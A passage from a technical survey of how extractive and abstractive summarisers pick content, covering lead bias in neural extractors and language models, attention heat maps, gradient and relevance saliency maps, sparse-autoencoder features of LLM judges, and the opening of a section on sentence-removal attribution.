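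The selected sentences constrain BART's rewriting only loosely. BART receives nothing else, so if a fact appears in none of them, its absence can be reliably traced to the scorer and the repetition check. But BART can still drop a selected sentence or add something that no sentence supports, and the scorer's numbers don't explain either change. Belila and colleagues say that the design considerably reduces invented content, but they measured only word overlap, which can't show whether it does.

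## Neural extractors that had learned to pick the opening sentences

A neural extractor scores sentences from vectors that nobody can interpret, so its developer has to guess why a sentence scores well. In 2016 a group at IBM tried to keep some of the readability of an additive score by having a neural network compute a few named quantities for each sentence and add them up. Two years later, other researchers found that extractors of this kind had learned little from news beyond picking an article's opening sentences, which the named quantities had not made obvious.

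### A score made of named terms

The system that Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou (2016), in *SummaRuNNer*, describe is a recurrent neural network, which reads a text in order and updates a vector at each step. One layer reads the words of each sentence forwards and backwards, and a second layer does the same with the sentences of the article. The result is a vector $h_j$ for each sentence $j$ and, from their average, a vector $d$ for the whole document. The program then goes through the sentences again from the top and gives each one a probability of belonging in the summary:

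$$P(y_j = 1) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{W_c h_j}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{h_j^{\top} W_s d}_{\text{salience}} - \underbrace{h_j^{\top} W_r \tanh(s_j)}_{\text{novelty}} + \underbrace{W_{ap}\, p_j^{a} + W_{rp}\, p_j^{r}}_{\text{position}} + b\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, as in an additive model. The $W$s and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The vector $s_j = \sum_{i<j} P(y_i = 1)\, h_i$ represents the summary so far by adding up the vectors of the earlier sentences, each weighted by its probability of being selected.

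The content term depends only on the sentence's vector. The salience term (the word has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere) depends on how the sentence relates to the whole document, and the novelty term is meant to penalise repetition of earlier selections. The model uses position twice, as the sentence's number ($p^a$) and as the segment of the document it falls in ($p^r$).

Nallapati and colleagues trained the system on oracle labels for CNN and Daily Mail stories. It scored 39.6 on ROUGE-1, against 39.2 for the lead baseline. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, it scored 35.3, against 35.5 for the baseline. With hindsight, the closeness of these scores was a clue that the system had learned to pick the opening sentences.

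They call the model "very interpretable" and illustrate this with a story about Bryan Redpath, a rugby coach who had left the club Sale Sharks. The values below are theirs, with the sentences shortened:

| Sentence | Salience | Content | Novelty | Position | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Redpath has left his coaching job | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2. He ends eight years at the club, five as a player | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
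| 3. He came back in 2012 as director of rugby | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4. He lost that post and became head coach | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5. He thanks the owners, players and staff | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 6. He thanks the supporters | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The model gives the highest probabilities to the fourth, second and third sentences. The opening sentence, which contains the news, has the lowest position value, so someone who looked only at this story would be unlikely to think that the model favours opening sentences.

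The table's values also can't be added up to compare the sentences' probabilities. Sentence 2 is ahead of sentence 4 on salience, novelty and position, and its four values have the higher sum, 3.3 to 3.2, yet its probability is lower. This is because Nallapati and colleagues rescaled each term before printing it, which removed the information about how much each one counts. The first sentence's high novelty doesn't depend on its content. No sentence comes before it, so $s_1$ and the novelty term are both zero.

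*Classify or Select*, a companion paper by Nallapati, Zhou and Ma (2016), prints the same table with identical values for a model with a different scoring formula, so it is unclear which of the two models the example describes.

### What the names guarantee

Before rescaling, the terms add up exactly to the log-odds of selection, as in an additive model. But the developers chose the terms' names, and nothing in training forces $W_c h_j$ to measure content, because the model is trained only to match the oracle labels. The vector $h_j$ comes from a network that has read the whole article in order, so it can also encode the sentence's position. If it does, part of the "content" score reflects position.

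The position terms are the exception because they depend only on where the sentence is. One could plot their value for every sentence number and segment, much like the position curve of an additive model, but the paper doesn't include such a plot.

*Classify or Select* does report something close to it. Its formula multiplies each named quantity by a single learned weight:

$$\text{score} = w_c\,\sigma(W_c^{\top} h_j) + w_s\,\sigma(\cos(h_j, d)) + w_p\,\sigma(W_p^{\top} p_j) - w_r\,\sigma(\cos(h_j, s_j)) + b,$$

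where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, a number between −1 and 1. For one model, which can pick sentences in any order, the weights came out at 42.75 for salience, 40.99 for redundancy, −31.09 for position and 14.83 for content. (The minus sign means nothing, since the numbers inside $W_p$ can reverse it.) Nallapati and colleagues concluded that salience and redundancy mattered most.

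They then removed one term at a time and found that the terms with the largest weights were not always the most important. Removing position, which had the third-largest weight, lowered the model's ROUGE-1 score the most, by 2.49 points. Removing content lowered it by 0.87 and removing salience by 0.73. Removing redundancy, which had the second-largest weight, lowered it by only 0.09.

Nallapati and colleagues suggest that correlations between the terms explain the mismatch. Another reason, which follows from the formula, is that the weights are not on the same scale. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, $\sigma(\cos)$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so salience can change the score by at most about 20. The position quantity can range from 0 to 1, so it can change the score by up to 31.

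In a second model, which goes through the sentences in order as SummaRuNNer does, removing the content term lowered the score most, by 1.31 points, and removing the position term lowered it by 0.65. The model may have relied more on meaning, but its content term could equally have carried position information too. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Shuffling sentences and removing words

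Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, studied the question without looking inside the models. They combined three ways of turning a sentence into a vector with four ways of selecting sentences, including SummaRuNNer's. They trained the combinations on three collections of news, personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings and medical articles.

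The elaborate designs were hardly better than the simple ones. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, the best and worst combinations differed by 0.56 points in ROUGE-2 recall. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words worked about as well as running a neural network over them. SummaRuNNer explicitly compares each sentence with the document (salience) and with the summary so far (novelty), but extractors without these terms generally did as well or better.

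To test for position, they trained an extractor on articles with the sentences in random order and then ran it on normal articles. An extractor that had been relying on sentence order should do worse after such training. To test for content, they deleted one class of words at a time, by replacing the word vectors with zeros, both in training and in testing. The scores are ROUGE-2 recall:

| Texts | Lead baseline | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled sentences | Loss from removing nouns |
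|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 0.1 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |
| News from the 2001–02 evaluations | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 0.4 |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| Meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 1.3 |

On news, an extractor did almost as well with nouns removed from its input as with them left in. An extractor trained on documents with their sentences out of order fell below the lead baseline on all three collections. Of these extractors, only SummaRuNNer's had position as an input. The others learned it from reading the sentences in sequence, which is good evidence that a sentence vector can encode position without an explicit position term.

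Kedzie and colleagues conclude that sentence position dominates what models learn from news, but not from other kinds of text. Their results for Reddit stories and meetings support this. The medical articles are a less clear case, because shuffling the sentences lowered the score by 16%, about the same proportion as on CNN and Daily Mail. Unlike the news extractors, though, the medical extractor also scored lower when the nouns were removed, and it stayed well above the lead baseline even with the sentences shuffled.

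Deleting one class of words at a time is a weak test, since the verbs may make up for missing nouns. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (Xing, Xiao and Carenini, 2021) provides a stronger one. It used a transformer, a type of network that has no information about the order of its inputs unless the developer supplies it. With both words and positions, the transformer averaged 32.27 over ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on CNN and Daily Mail. With words only, it averaged 29.24. With sentence positions only, and none of the text, it averaged 31.29.

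Shuffling is flawed too, because it also destroys the article's coherence, which the extractor may have relied on. So in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) made gentler changes to the articles they gave BanditSum, an extractor trained by trial and error to raise ROUGE. When they reversed the sentences in both training and test articles, BanditSum scored 33.59 on the same three-way average, close to the 33.85 it scored on normal articles. A reversed article makes little sense, so coherence can't have mattered much. But when they trained BanditSum on normal articles and tested it on reversed ones, its score dropped to 20.71.

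Another of their tests shows that the extractor's choices depended partly on content. They placed a sentence from an unrelated article at the top of each story. The lead baseline, which has to copy that sentence, lost 5.0 points. BanditSum lost 2.1, so it must often have skipped the unrelated sentence.

### How often the picks came from the top

Counting where the selected sentences come from is a much easier check. Padmakumar and He (2021), in *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information*, did this for PacSum, which ranks sentences by their similarity to others and also uses their order. On CNN and Daily Mail, 82.3% of PacSum's selections were among the first three sentences. Their own method ignores position and gives higher scores to sentences that make the rest of the article easier for a language model to predict. On the same data, 21.4% of its selections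 were among the first three.

Random choice would give roughly 11% for an article of average length, 27 sentences, so even the position-blind method selected sentences at the top more often than chance. But because it ignored position, it scored only 36.68 on ROUGE-1, against 39.69 for the lead baseline and 40.26 for PacSum.

News puts important facts first, so picking many opening sentences doesn't by itself prove that an extractor picks too many. When Grenander and colleagues chose three oracle sentences per article, 27% of them were in the lead, compared with 70% of BanditSum's selections. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences*, report 81% for an earlier neural extractor and 59% for their own, which rescored the remaining sentences after every pick and had the higher ROUGE score.

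If a model can't identify which later sentence matters, its best choice is an early one, and it will make that choice for nearly every article. A moderate tendency in the labels to favour early sentences then becomes almost a rule in the output.

Picking the opening sentences gives readers a poor summary when an article opens slowly. Grenander and colleagues cite a story about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after someone threatened it online because its owners had said they would not cater a same-sex wedding. The story's first three sentences include "What does it cost you? What do you gain?" and never mention the pizzeria.

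### Two repairs

Grenander and colleagues tried to make extractors select more sentences from further down the article. One method was to train in two stages, with two passes over articles whose sentences had been shuffled, then two over normal articles. This barely changed BanditSum's ROUGE scores, and the overlap with the lead rose slightly, from 69.9% to 70.8%. Apparently the extractor relearned its preference for opening sentences in the second stage.

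Their other method added a second objective, or auxiliary loss, to the training. For each sentence $s_i$, they computed its own ROUGE score $r$ against the human summary $G$ and turned these scores into shares:

$$P_R(i) = \frac{r(s_i, G)}{\sum_k r(s_k, G)}.$$

Training then penalised the model in proportion to how far its scores were from these shares. A good sentence near the end of an article thus received some credit even when the model would not have selected it. Overlap with the lead fell to 65.1%, and the average ROUGE score rose by about 0.15 points.

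The gain is statistically significant but tiny, and scores did not rise on all kinds of article. On the 100 test articles whose best sentences came earliest, the average score fell from 43.10 to 42.63. On the 100 where they came latest, it rose from 21.63 to 21.96, still far below the 42.21 that a perfect choice of sentences would have scored. A simpler method, which only penalised overconfident predictions, did slightly better on these late articles, at 22.12, so it is doubtful how much the ROUGE shares contributed.

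Xing and colleagues tried to remove the position information from the sentence vectors. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict from a sentence's vector which tenth of the article it came from. Then they froze the adversary and adjusted the extractor to keep selecting good sentences while making their position hard for the adversary to predict. They alternated between these two steps. When they used the same adversary throughout, the position information did not get weaker. The extractor encoded it in a form that this adversary couldn't detect, so they had to keep training new adversaries.

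They trained on CNN and Daily Mail but also tested on XSum, a set of BBC articles with much less lead bias. The scores are averages of the three ROUGE measures:

| Extractor | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 32.27 | 10.32 |
| Shuffled first stage | 32.27 | 10.47 |
| Adversarial training | 32.18 | 10.61 |
| No position input | 29.24 | 11.42 |

Adversarial training lowered the score on familiar news by 0.09 points and raised it on XSum by 0.29. Leaving out position raised the XSum score by 1.10 points but lowered the score on CNN and Daily Mail by three. A developer who knows that the articles will come from other sources might therefore do better to remove the position input than to use adversarial training. Xing and colleagues recommend their adversarial method when the mixture of sources is unknown.

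### Reading the terms and running experiments

Very little of this diagnosis came from reading the terms in a model's scoring formula. SummaRuNNer's formula showed the parts of each sentence's score, and position had the third-largest learned weight in *Classify or Select*. In the same paper, the position weight shrank to 0.20 after training on shuffled sentences. This confirms that the weight responds to a real signal, but the comparison required an experiment.

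A developer could, for instance, have averaged the position term over thousands of articles. This would have shown a preference for sentences near the top but missed any position information that reached the score through the sentence vectors. In an additive model with named features, a plot of the position term would have shown nearly all of the effect of position, because the model has no sentence vectors that could also encode it.

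Shuffling and reversing detect the effect however it enters the score, but they measure only an average and don't explain why the extractor picked the fourth sentence about Redpath. Counting needs no access to the model, so an outside auditor can do it and would have found the problem without knowing that SummaRuNNer had named terms. Reading the summaries also helped a little. Kedzie and colleagues noticed that the extractors had learned to skip quotations near the top of an article but often kept the fragment naming the speaker.

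To correct the preference for opening sentences, though, a developer needs to know which part of the model produces it. Deleting the position term from SummaRuNNer would have been easy, but the recurrent network could still have favoured those sentences.

### Position effects in language models' summaries

Language models have no list of named terms, so evidence about position has to come from comparing their summaries with their inputs. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger position effects in Llama-2 before it was trained as a chatbot than after. This suggests that the preference came from the initial training on large amounts of text, not from imitating news summaries.

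The effect also has a different shape. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) studied whether summaries were accurate and mostly found a U-shaped pattern, in which statements drawn from the first and last documents had better support than those from the middle. Reordering the documents confirmed that position mattered. With sets of about a hundred documents, moving the important ones from the beginning to the end raised the accuracy score of GPT-4o's summaries from 62.7 to 84.6. Telling the model to focus on a particular part improved accuracy somewhat, but summarising in stages reduced it. GPT-4o was also unreliable as a judge of accuracy when the order of the documents changed, so a developer who uses a language model to look for position effects may get results distorted by the same bias.

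Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how large the effect still is. *ARC* (2025) found a strong U-shaped pattern in summaries of legal opinions. The human reference summaries showed no such pattern, which rules out the explanation that the important arguments were at the beginning and end of the opinions. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) had models extract supporting passages along with the summary, and all the untuned models neglected the middle of the text. Training on shuffled documents reduced the bias but made the evidence and citations worse, a similar trade-off to that of the earlier fixes.

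Other studies found smaller effects. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), average similarity to the summary ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the source and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed) in all six possible orders. The summary was closest in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity score based on word vectors. Measures of word overlap and factual support showed no significant difference.

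Some studies found that position had almost no effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries that GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model wrote of 500 and 1,000 public comments, and found that how well a comment was represented did not depend consistently on its place in the list. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) varied whether the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first, which typically changed ROUGE-1 by less than two points.

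Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Lost After All* that many earlier studies traced summary content to the source by matching strings of words, which fails when a model rephrases heavily. They matched sentences by meaning instead and found that models draw on all parts of a document better than people had assumed. In Ma's study, however, the measure based on meaning detected a position effect that word overlap missed. Whether a study finds no position effect or a strong one may therefore depend partly on the measure, so a developer would do well to use both kinds and compare the results with human summaries of the same texts.

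Newer and larger models may also be less affected. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moved that document around. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 points for a small Qwen model and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Across their experiments, position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. But summarising differs from this test because there is no question to indicate which facts are important. A model that can find a fact anywhere in a long report may still favour facts from the first page when summarising it.

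## Reading a summariser's internals: attention maps, gradients and learned features

Shuffling an article can show that a summariser relies on position, but not which part of the network produces that reliance. To find out, researchers have examined the network's internal values. Attention weights were an obvious place to start because the network already computes them and they are easy to draw as a coloured map of the source.

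### From attention weights to a heat map

A transformer represents every word by a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each update mixes in information from other words, and the attention weights set the proportions. For word $i$, the network computes a query vector $q_i$. For every word $j$ that it can draw on, it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The weight on word $j$, and the mixture that results, are

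$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. If $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ comes to 2, 1.5 and 0 for three words, their weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

An abstractive summariser computes weights like these over the source each time it generates a word. A heat map colours the source words by their weights, either for one summary word or averaged over the whole summary. Adding up the weights of a sentence's words gives an attribution score for the sentence.

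Each layer of a transformer has several *heads*, which compute their own attention weights in parallel, so there is more than one map to choose from. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) complain in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* that published maps are typically cherry-picked.

A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence, since the value vector may contain little that affects the output. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "mayor" includes information from the words around it, so a map that highlights "mayor" may be showing the influence of its neighbours. Baan and colleagues admit that they, like most others, assume each vector still represents the word at its position.

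### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could often produce almost the same prediction. In *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had found these alternative weights separately for each input, which does not show that a model could have learned them in training. They also found that some classifiers did about as well when every word had the same weight, so attention weights could explain little about how those classifiers made their predictions.

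Before using attention weights to explain a summariser, one should find out whether its output depends on them. Baan and colleagues cite work by Vashishth and others which concluded that attention can help explain translation systems, where it matters a great deal, but not text classifiers, where it matters less. Summarisation is somewhere in between, because attention clearly helps but a word in a summary need not correspond to any particular word in the source.

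### A readable head that the summariser could do without

Baan and colleagues studied a transformer that summarised CNN and Daily Mail stories. It had 32 attention heads for reading the article and another 32 for weighting the article's words while writing the summary.

In the heat maps, some heads seemed to have a recognisable function. One highlighted locations, for example in a story about pests in British towns. Baan and colleagues checked such impressions on 1,000 articles by measuring how far the mix of word classes, weighted by a head's attention, differed from the mix in the article, what share of the attention weight fell on names, and how often the largest weight fell on a neighbouring word.

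Some of the heads were less specialised than they looked. Names made up about 10% of the words and received up to about 30% of the weight in these heads, but most of the weight still went to other words. The heads that focused on neighbouring words were much more consistent. Six of them put their largest weight on the previous or next word at least 80% of the time.

A second copy of the network, trained from different random starting values, had almost the same ROUGE-1 score (38.81 against 38.76) but no location head. On individual articles, the two copies' scores differed by an average of eight ROUGE points. An explanation of one copy based on its heads would therefore not apply to the other, even though a customer comparing their average scores would think them interchangeable.

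Baan and colleagues then switched off one head at a time. ROUGE-1 changed significantly only when they removed the "copy head", which the developers had trained to copy words directly from the article. Removing the location head made no significant difference, but this doesn't prove that the head did nothing. Several heads had similar specialities, so another may have made up for its loss. ROUGE might also barely change when a few place names are missing.

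In a further test, they put an adjustable gate on every head and retrained the network with a penalty for each open gate. The penalty pushed training to shut off, or prune, heads the network didn't need.

| Network | Heads pruned, of 64 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0 | 38.76 |
| Ordinary attention, low penalty | 2 | 39.12 |
| Ordinary attention, higher penalty | 34 | 38.67 |
| Sparse attention | 0 | 38.51 |
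| Sparse attention, pruned | 43 | 38.45 |

Removing 34 heads, including the location head, hardly changed the score. All the heads that focused on neighbouring words remained, making up almost half of the 30 heads left. When Baan and colleagues switched off single heads in this smaller network, ROUGE fell significantly for six of them, most of which were strong neighbouring-word heads.

Some of the heads that mattered were easy to interpret, but knowing that a network draws on the previous word doesn't explain why the summary mentions Birmingham. The location head might have helped explain that, but the network didn't need it.

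The "sparse" rows in the table come from Baan and colleagues' attempt to make attention easier to read. They replaced the usual formula with sparsemax, which sets small weights to exactly zero. The three words in the earlier example would get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In the part of the network that reads the article, 97% of the weights could become zero with almost no loss in ROUGE. With sparsemax in most of the network, the heads specialised more sharply, and switching off any one of nine heads now changed ROUGE significantly.

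The sparse network had even more attention heads that could be removed than the ordinary one, which casts doubt on this apparent progress. One of the few heads that remained in the encoder put almost all its weight on the word "the".

### Tracing a summary back through the network

Gradients avoid the problem of choosing a head, because they cover every route from the source to the output. If $F$ is the output and $x_j$ the vector of source word $j$, then for small changes $\delta_j$ to the words' vectors,

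$$F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_j \nabla_{x_j} F \cdot \delta_j .$$

If a word's gradient $\nabla_{x_j} F$ is large, the output is sensitive to that word. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the words, and colouring each word by the size of its gradient produces a *saliency map*.

*Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) used this technique to make summaries. Its program scored each sentence using gradients, ranked the sentences by score and built an extractive summary from the ranking. The score is therefore the actual basis for the selection, not a post-hoc explanation of it. But it doesn't explain why the network was so sensitive to a particular sentence.

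Gradients also describe only small changes, so they can miss the importance of a fact that the article states twice, as deleting a single sentence can.

Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, used a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score that the network gave to a word of the summary and passes that score back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed. Leaving out constants and a small stabilising term, the relevance of unit $i$ is

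$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ij}$ the strength of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer. A word of the source can end up with positive relevance, if it favoured the summary word, or negative relevance, if it counted against it.

Tuckey and colleagues applied this to a recurrent network with attention, trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories. The network's summaries were poor even for the time and tended to be repetitive. The researchers made a separate map for each of the first 50 words of a summary, and the 50 maps for any one article were almost identical. In a story about a plane crash, the maps for "the" and "investigation" highlighted mainly the same source words. Neither highlighted "video", although the summary was largely about a video.

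The attention weights changed drastically from one summary word to the next and had no visible relation to the maps. Blocking the relevance that passed through attention barely altered the maps. Tuckey and colleagues infer that this network got most of its information about the article through the vector that the reading part passes to the writing part, rather than through attention. If so, an attention heat map would have been quite misleading. The result may also be partly due to the method. Recurrent networks use "gates" to control how much information gets through, and the propagation rule gives all the relevance to the information and none to the gate, so it could miss a selection that the gates had made.

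To check the maps, Tuckey and colleagues averaged the size of each source word's relevance over the 50 maps, deleted the highest-ranking words and had the network write a new summary. As a control, they deleted the lowest-ranking words instead. They show two examples, each with 7% of the words deleted. For the plane-crash story, deleting the highest-ranking words reduced the summary to a string of placeholders for unknown words, while deleting the lowest-ranking ones left it much as it was. For a story about executions in Pakistan, there was no clear difference between the two deletions.

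They say that other articles also fell into one group or the other but give no overall figures, so we don't know how often the maps passed. They had also tried several ways of combining the maps and kept the one that seemed to work best, which favours the method. The test checks only the average map, so even for the plane crash it supports a claim about which words the summary as a whole depended on, not about why the network wrote "investigation".

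Still, neither map had looked more convincing than the other before the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally against judging explanations by appearance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Similarly, the paper points out that saliency methods and several others can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A map that looks sensible for a trained summariser is therefore weak evidence unless the same method produces a clearly worse one for an untrained summariser.

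### Building readable patterns into the model

Researchers can write an attention head's pattern as a rule, force a model to follow it, and see whether the model improves, rather than asking whether the pattern explains the model's behaviour. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) does this with BERTSum, an extractive summariser built on the pre-trained transformer BERT.

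They first estimated from gradients how much each head contributed to BERTSum's performance and took the top three in every layer. They then examined these heads' weights on five articles, which took less than an hour. A pattern had to be expressible as a yes-or-no condition $P(x_i, x_j)$ on a pair of words, such as "these are the same word". To make sure that a pattern was not peculiar to the five articles, they computed for every head $h$, over a larger set of articles $X$,

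$$GR(P,h) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, \mathbb{1}[P(x_i, x_j)],$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words in article $x$ and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This is the share of the head's weight that fits the pattern. They kept a pattern if at least one head scored more than three standard deviations above the average head.

Three patterns passed: attention weight on other occurrences of the same word, on words in the same sentence, and on the word just before or after. Some important attention heads followed no pattern that Li and colleagues could describe.

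They then trained small transformers in which some heads could follow only these patterns. Restricting four of the eight heads in each layer raised ROUGE-1 from 40.50 to 41.42 on CNN and Daily Mail stories, and from 45.86 to 47.11 on New York Times articles, which they had not used to find the patterns. Restricting all eight heads worked about as well (41.37 and 47.17) and removed 86% of the connections between words, which can reduce the computation needed.

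The gain depended on combining patterns:

| Patterns added | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Same word | +0.03 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 |
| Neighbouring words | −0.16 |
| Same word and same sentence | +0.84 |
| Same word and neighbouring words | +0.07 |
| Same sentence and neighbouring words | −0.01 |
| All | +0.92 |

The single patterns in the table achieved almost nothing, so it is unlikely that just any restriction on attention would have helped. Li and colleagues suggest that the successful pair lets the network find repeated words and then collect the information sentence by sentence, so that sentences full of frequent words score highly. If that is right, the network was computing something close to the "key" words of the 1960s.

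The neighbouring-word pattern added only 0.08 points to that pair, whereas Baan and colleagues found that heads with this pattern were the most important. The difference may come from the task, since an abstractive summariser has to put words in a grammatical order, while an extractive one copies whole sentences.

Adding the patterns to BERTSum itself, in extra heads, raised its ROUGE-1 score from 42.33 to 42.58. Extra heads without the patterns gave 42.34, so the gain came from the patterns. The gain is small, presumably because BERTSum had already learned them.

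Li and colleagues argue that the new models are more interpretable because we know for certain what the restricted heads can draw on. They are right, and a heat map does not offer that certainty. But a head restricted to repeated words still passes on a vector of unnamed numbers, which the later layers can use in any way, so the restriction only narrows down the possible reasons the model chose a sentence. Li and colleagues did not test whether people understood the new models any better.

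### Learned features and their published descriptions

More recently, researchers studying language models have tried to name what the vectors contain. The individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite the vector as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Some features have a clear meaning, such as a well-known one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Public databases hold descriptions of such features, written by a language model from the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

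*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) used these tools on judges, which are language models that grade summaries. It did not study any model in the act of writing a summary. The results are still a useful warning, because anyone explaining a summariser's choices from its features would use the same kind of dictionary and the same descriptions.

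Two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, graded 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues recorded each judge's internal vector just before it gave its grade. They then looked for features that were active more often than expected on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on those they had rated poorly. In Gemma 3 they found 42 to 87 such features for each criterion, compared with only 2 to 5 when they randomly shuffled the experts' ratings, so most of the features were not due to chance.

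Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' ratings from these features. In seven of eight cases, its predictions agreed with the experts better than the judge's own grades did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemma 3's grades for coherence scored 0.50 and the predictions from its features scored 0.68. For fluency, the grades scored −0.42 and the predictions 0.56. Part of that gain came from learning how the experts used the scale, because a model trained only on the probabilities that Gemma 3 gave to each grade reached 0.38.

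The features' published descriptions, however, rarely fit the criteria. The four criteria together involved 140 different features in Gemma 3, of which 113 had a published description. Thirty-six descriptions were about numbers or quantities, 21 about computer code or markup, 6 about greetings and 50 about other topics with no evident connection to judging text. Haldar and colleagues also searched the descriptions for words related to the four criteria, counting a feature once for each criterion it served. Only 17% matched, and most of the matches were accidental ("code structure delimiters" matched because of the word "structure"). A few did fit, such as "errors and mistakes".

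The mismatch has innocent explanations. The judge was about to output a number, so number features were likely to be active. The descriptions also summarise how a feature behaves on general web text, where a feature that helps to detect a bad summary may respond mostly to something else. But a developer who looked up the features behind a summariser's choice could be misled in the same way, and the list would look quite authoritative. Haldar and colleagues add that their evidence is only correlational. They did not change any features to see whether the grades changed, so the judges may not have used those features at all.

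### How complete an account is possible?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have scaled back their hopes of explaining a whole network. DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 18 months.

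Lindsey reports better progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which one model puts an internal vector into words and another tries to rebuild the vector from those words alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The text describes the vector at that moment rather than how a feature behaves on web text in general, so it might avoid the mismatch that Haldar and colleagues found. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit a model for unsafe behaviour, not to explain summaries.

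Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. It argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, a developer could name most of the neurons active when a model selects content for a summary, but would still have to switch some of them off to see whether the summary changes.

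## Removing source sentences to see what a language model's summary depends on

Switching off a neuron requires access to the network's internals, but a developer can run a similar test without that access by deleting sentences from the source and recording how the summary changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, turned this into a procedure that gives each source sentence an attribution score for any statement in a language model's output.

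### What caused a statement and what supports it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues borrow two terms from earlier work by Worledge and others. *Contributive* attribution identifies the source sentences that caused a model to write a statement, and *corroborative* attribution identifies those that support the statement, as a source link does.

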